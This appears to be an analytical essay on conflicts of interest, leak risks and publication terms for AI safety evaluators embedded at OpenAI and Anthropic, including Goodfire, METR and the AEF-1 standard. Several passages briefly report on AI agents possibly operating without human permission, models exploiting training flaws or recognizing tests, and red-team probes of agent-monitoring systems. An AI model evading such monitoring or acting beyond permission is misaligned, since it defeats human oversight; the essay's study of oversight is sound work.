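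Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software would remain open source and would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". The open-source licence gives this promise some force because anyone may copy and change the published code. If OpenAI neglected the tests for Claude or Gemini, other programmers could maintain their own version. Users can also read the code to see whether an attack targets one company's weaknesses. But the founders did not say how long this support would last or what standard it would meet, and even if the tool works with every model, its best new tests may still come to OpenAI's models first.

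Leakage received less attention. Scale had promised to keep customers' confidential information from Meta, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor the founders' post included a similar promise about Promptfoo customers' test results. A bank that uses Promptfoo to attack an application built on Claude may find weaknesses in Claude that OpenAI would like to know about. How much OpenAI could learn depends on what the software sends to Promptfoo's servers and what customers tell Promptfoo's support staff. Customers who run the open-source version on their own machines can limit both.

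### Contract terms for a change of ownership

An evaluator's owner can change after a customer has shared secrets with it, so checking ownership beforehand isn't enough. A change-of-control clause gives the customer certain rights if someone else takes over the evaluator. Little is public about Scale's contracts, although two sources told Reuters that their structure could let Google leave quickly.

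Change-of-control clauses commonly take effect when a buyer gets more than half of the voting shares. Meta bought a non-voting 49% stake in Scale, so such a clause would not have applied. Even a rule that applied to every share purchase would not have covered Google's deal with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025. CNBC reported that Google spent about $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff and license some of its technology, without investing in the company. An evaluator's contract would therefore have to cover a rival hiring its leaders, as well as minority stakes such as Anthropic's in Goodfire, which has worked inside OpenAI.

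A duty to give notice of a deal lets the developer stop sharing new material with the evaluator, but the developer can't take back what the evaluator has already seen. Notice is most useful before a deal closes, when buyers and sellers most want secrecy. News of Meta's deal with Scale leaked only a few days before the announcement.

A right to terminate lets the developer leave the contract without a penalty. A developer buying training data can go to another supplier, but one in the middle of a safety evaluation may have nobody to finish the tests before release. A developer could also use the change of ownership as an excuse to drop an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Requiring the evaluator to hand unfinished work to an agreed replacement would reduce both problems, but it would also expose the developer's secrets to another organization.

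The contract can also require the evaluator to return or delete the developer's data. This removes the files, but not what people remember of them or what the evaluator has learned about designing tests. A neutral third party could keep a sealed copy of the test transcripts in case the new owner gives readers a reason to check a published finding.

Restrictions on what work staff can take on come closest to addressing the problem that they remember a developer's secrets. An evaluator can ask staff who have seen those secrets to accept a cooling-off period, or the buyer can agree to keep them off competing projects. The second option is more practical in California, which largely refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from working for a competitor, but the buyer has to agree to it. Keeping Wang off competing projects would also have defeated the purpose of hiring him, since his job at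 Meta was to lead its AI work. Staff can also leave without an acquisition, as when some left the research group Epoch AI to found the start-up Mechanize.

A hypothetical case shows how much these terms could protect a developer. Suppose it shares one valuable secret with its evaluator each month, and each secret remains useful to a rival for a year. If a rival then buys the evaluator without warning, 12 secrets are still useful. A month's notice lets the developer withhold the latest one, which leaves 11. If the staff who know the secrets also stay away from the rival's projects for six months, 5 are still useful when those staff join the projects. The waiting period accounts for six of the seven secrets protected, but it is the hardest term to get.

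Bias can begin before the sale. An evaluator in private talks with a buyer already has a reason to please it, and a harsh report on the buyer's competitor might do so. Readers can't allow for this while the talks are secret. If the evaluator later disclosed when the talks began, readers could at least reassess the reports it had written since then.

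## Goodfire inside OpenAI, with Anthropic as an investor

A developer may also admit an evaluator that a rival already partly owns. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four embedded evaluators, which OpenAI calls "assessors". Anthropic had publicly invested in Goodfire nineteen months earlier.

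### Anthropic's stake

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that works on interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its answers. Anthropic took part in its $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the round. Goodfire was the first company in which Anthropic invested directly, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025).

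Neither announcement gave the size of Anthropic's investment. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news summary, puts it at $1 million. If Anthropic paid the same price per share as the other new investors, it got less than 2% of Goodfire, because the company must have been worth more than the $50 million the new investors put in.

Anthropic probably still owns the shares, though this is unclear. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among the investors in that round, although the list ends with "and others". SV Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) lists Anthropic as neither an existing nor a new investor. But an investor can keep its shares without joining a later round, and The Information still described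 Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed" in November 2026.

There is no public sign that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A stake of under 2% wouldn't normally give it any, although small investors sometimes negotiate special rights, such as regular access to financial information. Bak-Coleman, the critic whose essays on the AI Evaluator Forum appeared in November and December 2026, points out that the public announcements don't address the question.

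Menlo also connects Goodfire and Anthropic. Menlo partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board in 2025, and some of Goodfire's earliest money came from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo and Anthropic lead jointly. Directors can usually see a company's plans and major contracts. Das's duty as a director is to Goodfire, and nothing public suggests that he has told Anthropic anything he shouldn't. Still, Goodfire could fully disclose Anthropic's shares without mentioning the connection through Menlo.

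### What Goodfire does at OpenAI

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in those numbers that correspond to something recognizable, such as the model classifying its input as a likely test. They can then watch for these patterns while the model trains, which can reveal a problem before it shows in the model's answers.

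Goodfire's researchers will do this work inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's software. They will monitor training runs, trace the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment, which means getting models to act as their developers intend. Goodfire says it will have "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called these the vaguest terms of the four agreements. According to IT之家, the access includes internal signals from the training process, which is much more than sending prompts and reading the replies.

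Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. OpenAI's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi, adds that Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses". This commits Goodfire to publishing something, but not to a final report or a verdict on whether OpenAI's models are safe. Under its more specific terms, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

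Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and the description supports him. An evaluator normally reports on a model someone else built. Goodfire will also help OpenAI fix its models, so if it later publishes a finding that one of them is well aligned, it will partly be evaluating its own work. This problem would exist even if Anthropic had never invested.

### Leaks towards Anthropic, leniency towards OpenAI

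Anthropic's stake creates a greater risk of leaks than of bias. Someone who watches a training run can learn what data the developer uses, which methods it has tried and where they fail, all of which would be useful to Anthropic. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that AI companies worry about evaluators' staff taking such information to rivals.

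Goodfire could also pass on OpenAI's knowledge through its product, without disclosing anything confidential. It sells its technology to other organizations, and what its researchers learn at OpenAI about catching faults early in training could improve that technology. If Anthropic or Google then bought it, they would benefit from OpenAI's experience. Goodfire also has its own use for such knowledge, since SV Daily describes it as one of a group of research companies pursuing new training methods that the largest developers have neglected. A rule against talking to Anthropic wouldn't prevent any of this, so OpenAI would need a contract that says which improvements Goodfire may keep.

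*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that agreements with embedded evaluators cover conflicts of interest as well as security. Its suggested controls include company-managed devices, escorted access, activity logs and the least access the task requires. OpenAI lists a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its own protocols. In many cases it also approves each member of an evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI could use that power to keep out a researcher who is about to join Anthropic, but also one known for harsh reports.

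Some restrictions that critics dislike also make leaks less likely. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Without Slack access, evaluators can't pass the messages to Anthropic, but they may also miss evidence of problems, such as an engineer admitting that a safety test was broken.

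Any bias in Goodfire's findings probably favours OpenAI, because Goodfire depends on OpenAI for access and may want more work from it. Anthropic, as a shareholder, gains if Goodfire does well, which is more likely if OpenAI is a satisfied partner. Anthropic could gain more from a report that damaged OpenAI, but it would have to influence Goodfire to write one, and no such influence has come to light. OpenAI's researchers can check most of what Goodfire tells them against their own data, but outsiders who read only the published findings can't.

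### OpenAI's attempt to buy Goodfire

On the day of the announcement, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

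According to IT之家's summary of the reporting, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or forming some other commercial partnership. The suggested price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The companies didn't reach a deal because Goodfire's managers thought they could create more long-term value by staying independent and selling to several AI developers.

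A possible sale to OpenAI creates a larger conflict than Anthropic's investment. At a price of $5 billion, Anthropic's stake of under 2% would be worth less than $100 million, while Goodfire's founders, staff and other investors would share more than $4.9 billion. OpenAI could make another offer, and a harsh public report might deter it. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it can say no to OpenAI. But its reported reason was commercial, and a company that wants several developers as customers has an incentive to stay on good terms with all of them.

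### AEF-1 step by step

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, on 4 December 2025. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum and is now one of OpenAI's other embedded evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard as saying that a credible evaluation needs enough technical access, computing power and time, and an evaluator who is free to choose the methods and present the results. At a minimum, technical access means being able to put open-ended queries to the model. Ideally, it also includes access to the model's internals, which Goodfire's work requires.

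AEF-1's parts on conflicts of interest depend on who counts as the "system provider", its term for the developer under test. Here that is OpenAI, and Anthropic is a direct competitor.

Section 2.2, which Bak-Coleman quotes, bans organizational or financial control by the system provider. OpenAI doesn't own Goodfire, so Goodfire would pass unless their contract gave OpenAI control in some other way. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire would have failed and could no longer have presented its work at OpenAI as independent under AEF-1. Anthropic's shares don't affect this condition, and wouldn't even if Anthropic owned all of Goodfire, because Anthropic isn't the system provider.

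If Goodfire evaluated Claude instead, Anthropic would become the system provider and OpenAI the competitor. Goodfire would then have to show that Anthropic's stake and any rights attached to it didn't amount to control. It probably could, since Anthropic holds less than 2% of the shares.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, and its numbered items list particular kinds. As Bak-Coleman paraphrases item 3, Goodfire would have to disclose any equity that a competitor holds in it. Item 3 would therefore cover Anthropic's stake, however small, unless Anthropic has sold its shares.

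Item 5, the employment question, covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation. The answer would have to include a Goodfire researcher with a part-time job at Anthropic, but not Cammarata, who has left OpenAI, or a researcher with a job offer from either company. The omission of job offers matters more for the evaluators in a later section.

None of the items Bak-Coleman quotes mentions an offer to buy the evaluator. The talks between OpenAI and Goodfire would come under the general duty in section 2.4 if Goodfire judged them relevant. It would be hard to argue that they were irrelevant, because OpenAI had recently considered paying billions of dollars for the company that was about to assess it.

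AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, any staff who also work for OpenAI or Anthropic, and arguably the takeover talks. It would rule out only one of the arrangements discussed here, control by OpenAI. These conditions concern the independence of the findings and wouldn't stop a secret from reaching Anthropic.

### The gap on control by a competitor

Bak-Coleman is right that the wording of section 2.2 leaves out control by a competitor. He uses Goodfire only to show how this gap could matter, and does not claim that Anthropic controls it.

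Item 5 covers staff who work for "direct competitors", so the drafters evidently had rivals in mind there. Adding the same words to section 2.2 would close the gap. Goodfire would still pass if Anthropic has only a small stake and no special powers, so the change would burden the field very little. Adan and colleagues also leave out rivals. They define an independent evaluation as one free from undue influence by the developer under test or the infrastructure provider, and a competitor that owns the evaluator may be neither.

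The AI Evaluator Forum later published a stricter open letter on 18 September 2026, two months before OpenAI's announcement. Transluce now puts the number of signatories at more than 200. The letter's ban on evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern would cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Bak-Coleman's November essay quotes only the opening of this condition, which calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and leaves out the sentence that addresses much of his later complaint.

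| Arrangement while Goodfire evaluates OpenAI | AEF-1 | Open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a small stake in Goodfire | Goodfire must disclose it | Unclear whether this counts as ownership, but Goodfire must disclose and mitigate the conflict |
| Anthropic controls Goodfire | Section 2.2 doesn't rule it out, but Goodfire must disclose Anthropic's equity | Ruled out |
| OpenAI controls Goodfire | Ruled out | Ruled out |
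| Goodfire sells a lot of software to Anthropic | Section 2.2 doesn't rule it out unless OpenAI has control | Ruled out |
| A Goodfire researcher on the project also works for Anthropic | Goodfire must disclose it | Goodfire must disclose and mitigate the conflict |

Goodfire could have more trouble with the letter's rule against other significant business with frontier AI companies than with its rule on ownership, because Goodfire reportedly hopes to sell to several of them. It says it has already deployed its technology with partners including Microsoft. The letter seems to include Microsoft among frontier AI companies, since it cites a post by Microsoft's chief executive among the calls for embedded evaluation. Whether Goodfire's business with Microsoft is significant depends on its share of Goodfire's revenue, which Goodfire hasn't disclosed.

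Several of the letter's other conditions would require changes at OpenAI. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, full editorial control and a direct line to the company's board. They should publish their findings and evidence, with redactions allowed only temporarily and for a short list of reasons. They should also be protected from retaliation, including by funding that continues after an unflattering report.

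OpenAI followed the letter's advice to use more than one evaluator, but it gave each of the four a different task. A second evaluator could expose a biased finding if it examined the same thing as the first. Transluce, however, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, so it wouldn't necessarily find a fault in a training run that Goodfire's monitoring missed.

In reply to critics, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. OpenAI is right that there are no binding or widely accepted standards, but it could have adopted the letter's conditions or explained publicly why it rejected some of them.

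### A rule from medicine

Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with the American Heart Association's rule, under which a panellist with a tie to a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. The equivalent here would be a tie to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The cardiologists' rule has an advantage over AEF-1 because it takes the decision away from the person with the conflict, so readers have less need to discount the findings. Under AEF-1, Goodfire could disclose Anthropic's stake and change nothing else, leaving readers to work out how much to discount its findings.

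It is hard to apply to Goodfire, however. A guideline panel has many members, and those without a tie can still vote. Anthropic's stake is in the whole company, so the tie applies to every Goodfire employee. Much of the work also doesn't end in a vote. Goodfire might tell OpenAI's engineers that a model has started to exploit a flaw in its training tasks, and they would fix the flaw the next day.

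The rule would fit a published verdict better. Goodfire could supply the analysis and answer questions about it, while an evaluator with no tie to either company decided what the evidence showed. This would protect the verdict, but the second evaluator would need much of the same confidential material, so OpenAI would have to trust one more organization with it.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

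Anthropic's investment is easy to describe because Goodfire has shareholders. Transluce and METR are nonprofits with no shares for a rival to buy, so AEF-1's item on competitors' equity doesn't cover a competitor's financial influence over them. The nearest equivalent to a rival's investment is a donor who owns part of one developer and funds evaluations of another.

Bak-Coleman argued in November that much of the field works this way, with billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities, which in turn fund evaluators that call themselves independent. In December he added that AEF-1 lets donors keep stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. His example is a man who invests in his daughter's AI company while his charity funds the evaluation organization his son runs. If the son evaluated the daughter's company, no specific question in the checklist would reveal the father's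 investment. If the son evaluated one of her competitors instead, the father would have a stake in a rival of the company being evaluated.

The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might still cover the father's shares, but the evaluator would have to know about them and decide they were relevant. A small organization that receives a grant through a large foundation may not know about the donor's private investments. A specific question would at least prompt the evaluator to ask.

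Bak-Coleman describes the pattern in his text but names no individual donor there. The specific links are in an interactive chart that he built with extensive help from AI, and he invites corrections to it. Showing that a given donor has a conflict would take more than the chart. It would require records that the donor owned the shares at the time of the evaluation and that the donor's money reached the evaluator, along with evidence that the evaluator was testing a competitor. Even this would not show that the conflict of interest had biased the evaluator's findings.

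He expects some readers to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This answers the charge that the donors will get richer, but the charity can give away more when the shares rise. An evaluator that relies on the charity then has its own indirect interest in the developer's success, so moving the shares can bring the conflict closer to the evaluator.

An invented example suggests how large that interest might be. Suppose a charity owns $1 billion of shares in one developer and each year gives away 5% of their value, or $50 million, including $1 million to an evaluator that tests a rival developer. A damning report on the rival raises the value of the charity's shares by 10%, which is a generous assumption. The charity gains $100 million, and if it keeps giving in the same proportions, the evaluator's grant grows by $100,000 a year. If the charity were displeased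 and ended the grant, the evaluator would lose $1 million a year, ten times as much.

The evaluator in this example has more to lose if the grant ends than to gain from the share price. Selling its shares would remove the charity's financial reason to want a damning report, and committing several years of funding in advance would make it harder for the charity to press for one. The open letter's request for secure funding is meant to protect evaluators from the companies they work inside, but such funding would also help protect them from donors.

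Adan and colleagues take a more favourable view of charitable money. In their study of evaluation projects in Africa, they count grants as under the evaluator's control while the funding lasts, because an AI company can't withdraw them at will. They count computing credits from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control. The distinction is reasonable, since a grant protects an evaluator from the developer it is testing. But that protection ends when the funding does, and the distinction ignores what the donor owns.

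### Disclosure or exclusion

After Bak-Coleman's first essay, some people involved in the Forum's work contacted him about AEF-1. The standard partly answered his essay, since it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts, but it also led him to write a second essay on the gaps in its rules. In its letter, the Forum concedes that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective.

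The usual argument for disclosure over exclusion is that there are few experts, and Goodfire's team illustrates this. Menlo's 2025 announcement lists Tom McGrath, who helped found DeepMind's interpretability team, and Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four evaluators. Cammarata started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection to a developer would exclude many of the people who created the field. Medical societies can more easily ask a cardiologist with a conflict not to vote, because many other cardiologists are available.

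Money is also scarce. An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies and donations from their shareholders has to find someone else to pay for its staff and computing. If it can't, it may close or go back to charging the companies it evaluates, which would create a more familiar and probably stronger conflict of interest.

Bak-Coleman answers that good intentions and individual circumstances don't settle whether the public will trust the system. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with an oil fortune funded the organizations that checked them. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. By that test, Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire probably wouldn't do much to reduce a reader's trust in Goodfire's findings about OpenAI,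 but a recent $5 billion approach from OpenAI probably would.

The comparison with oil is weaker on one point, because BP and Shell don't gain much from each other's accidents, whereas a donor with shares in one AI developer might gain from a bad report on another. The donor's interest in the whole industry and its interest in one company can therefore bias the evaluator in opposite directions. Readers who are told only that a funder "has investments in AI" don't know which way to adjust.

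The shortage of experts justifies tolerating some ties, but not keeping them secret. Evaluators could ask each major funder which AI developers it owns shares in, and publish the answers with every report. They would have to ask again for each evaluation, because a funder that had no stake when the grant began may have bought one since. Funders who value their privacy may refuse, and an evaluator with few other sources of money will find it hard to insist.

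## METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI: confidentiality when one evaluator sees two rivals

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees, so as an organization it has no obvious reason to favour one large developer over another. But it could pass confidential information between competitors, because it works with so many of them. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as early as March 2023, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and has since run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

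### The four-company exercise of early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the broadest of these projects, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its research was progressing. METR wanted to know whether a company's own AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't yet make such an operation very hard to stop.

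METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four. A company could have a fact removed or published without the company's name. All four saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but none had the right to approve it.

METR had less freedom when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It worked under a standard NDA, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

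The pilot also let any company withdraw silently before approving its disclosures, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR was finding.

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it hoped to combine its assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry. But its 2026 report avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR said its need for good working relationships affected the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, which is ordinary editing. The lack of comparisons is a larger loss, because readers can't tell which of the four companies supervises its agents worst, even though METR has seen inside all of them.

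### METR's confidentiality levels and silos

METR also keeps the companies' information apart internally. In February 2026, METR described a policy with six confidentiality levels, from public information to "internally siloed" projects. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model's abilities, its testing schedule or its developer. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows its real name.

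Technical controls support the policy. Only researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model and read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's software that other staff can't open. The names of documents and chat channels include their confidentiality level. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

The policy lists mistakes that are easy to make, such as putting sensitive details in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting on a prediction market about something METR has inside knowledge of. Another is confirming that METR has no access to a model. If an employee confirms this for three companies and declines to comment on a fourth, the listener can guess that METR is working with the fourth.

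METR staff are allowed to say that METR found one company's model better than another's at a given kind of task. Outside official statements, they are asked not to say that no company is close to some capability, because listeners could take this as a hint about unreleased models.

These measures are mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems. METR says they also reduce the danger from a dishonest employee by limiting what each person knows. But METR doesn't say in its description whether a researcher who has finished work on one company's unreleased model may start on a rival's.

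Knowledge can also spread through METR's methods, which are more widely available within the organization than the companies' secrets. METR's *Updates* page lists two similar three-week exercises. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR employee looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The second, published in October, was a test of OpenAI's system. Anything METR learned at Anthropic about where such systems fail would have been useful at OpenAI. That probably improved the second test, but OpenAI would be benefiting from something METR learned inside a competitor.

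METR also can't fully silo what it learns from each company if it is to draw conclusions about the industry. It could have written most of the four-company report from facts the companies had approved. But it also judged whether the redacted facts mattered to its conclusions, which only someone who knew those facts could do.

An evaluator with several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

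### What developers fear and what an NDA can enforce

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations between the evaluators and the two companies. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and worried that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the remedies under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

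Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But with new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports but did redact confidential information. Neither reply contradicts the companies' reported fear of leaks. The sources said Anthropic's position had changed between 5 and 8 October, so they and Anthropic may partly have been describing different stages of the talks.

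The usual legal protection is a non-disclosure agreement. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing a company's confidential information without its consent. Courts can enforce such a promise when a breach leaves evidence, such as a published paragraph, a copied file or an email to a competitor. The company can ask a judge to stop further disclosure and order compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit deters most people. But compensation would rarely cover the loss. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is a large sum for a nonprofit but small compared with the trillion-dollar valuations the companies are seeking.

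People who sign an NDA still remember what they saw. If OpenAI's engineers could tell from a METR researcher's unsurprised look that a training method had already failed at Anthropic, and OpenAI then dropped the method, Anthropic would find it almost impossible to prove that she was the reason. Some commercial NDAs allow for this with a "residuals clause", which lets staff use whatever they remember without the help of notes.

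An NDA can also stop the researcher from using what she remembers in ways that would be good for safety. If she found a dangerous flaw in how Anthropic monitors its agents and suspected that OpenAI had the same one, she would need Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI. An agreement could allow such warnings after the first company has had time to fix the flaw. Security researchers already do something similar when they find flaws in widely used software.

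Company observers can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or entering the wrong meeting, but they can't control what she remembers. They can also make staff less candid. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, Reuters reported, which would have to take place without a company observer in the room.

### Three engagements compared

METR has worked inside both companies under very different terms. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to test how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. CNA reported that both researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

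OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Publishing less was reasonable because a detailed account of security weaknesses could help an attacker. The rule barring the evaluators from independently disclosing OpenAI's redactions is harder to justify, because they could have told readers that something was missing without describing the weakness.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff got company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

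Reports differ on what these six people can see. Reuters wrote that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture would remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, listed customer data, privileged information and some details of architecture as information Anthropic could redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, agrees with the earlier version. The difference matters because METR's staff could leak information they have seen, even if Anthropic redacts it from what METR publishes.

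OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 gave METR the narrower task of looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR could choose what to investigate within that run, using saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published in the newsletter thezvi, quotes an OpenAI footnote conceding that this was less than METR had proposed. There was only preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

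| Term | OpenAI pilot, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One METR researcher could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff | Six METR staff have access similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR can examine models and records from one large training run |
| Payment | No fee | No fee | No fee |
| Publication | A broad public summary, with the 61-page report kept private | METR publishes without prior approval | METR publishes after OpenAI's redactions |
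| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Right to dispute redactions | METR couldn't independently disclose them | METR can question them publicly | OpenAI has announced no specific right for METR |

The most important blank is in the last column. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions, which would be an improvement on the summer pilot. Apollo Research, another evaluator embedded at OpenAI, can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR may have similar rights, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

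Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous of three tiers it is developing. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after this review. A trial period is a sensible way to test whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to write a review Anthropic will like, because Anthropic decides whether to promote SecureBio. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by basing promotion on how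 well an evaluator handles confidential information, and publishing that rule in advance.

Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which runs a marketplace for AI models. Unlike METR, Hugging Face has a business that could profit from what its staff learned at Anthropic, so giving it the same access would be riskier.

### Should an evaluator work inside two rivals at once?

The ban that Reuters described could apply to individual evaluators or to whole organizations. A ban on organizations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic, which had given office space to six METR staff by mid-October, and OpenAI, which named METR as an embedded evaluator a month later. METR made agreements with both, so neither company seems to have insisted on a ban on organizations.

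A ban on the same person working at both companies would burden METR less, but if it covered only simultaneous work, it would allow back-to-back assignments. METR's researcher finished the pilot at OpenAI on 11 August. METR's study of how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic began on 12 August, according to a METR statement reposted in German by uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Nothing public suggests that the same person did both jobs, but only a cooling-off period would have prevented it.

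METR is too small to keep its teams separate for long. Its website lists about two dozen technical staff. If METR assigned six people to each of the four companies in the early 2026 exercise, as it does for Anthropic, it would have almost nobody left to design new tests or replace someone during a cooling-off period.

The strongest reason to let one organization see several developers' data is that it can tell what is normal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With the same data from OpenAI, METR could tell whether Anthropic had found an unusually good method or the whole industry was accelerating. Governments might respond very differently to the two. But the information that would explain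 the difference is also what Anthropic most wants to keep from OpenAI, so the most useful comparisons carry the highest risk of leaks.

Comparison also helps an evaluator judge a company's arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that that section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR could reach that verdict from the evidence and reasoning alone, but an evaluator who has seen how other companies measure the same risk can also say what better evidence would look like and whether it is practical to collect.

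An organization-wide ban on working with rival companies would reduce leaks between them but could make bias worse. An evaluator that works with four companies can lose access to one and keep operating. If it were restricted to one company, it would depend on that company completely and be under more pressure to be lenient.

Anthropic compares its new arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a regulator that also supervises each bank's competitors, and banks accept this. But banks can't choose their examiners or end their access, and examiners have legal duties of secrecy that go beyond a private contract. METR has similar access to competing companies without the same legal authority or protection.

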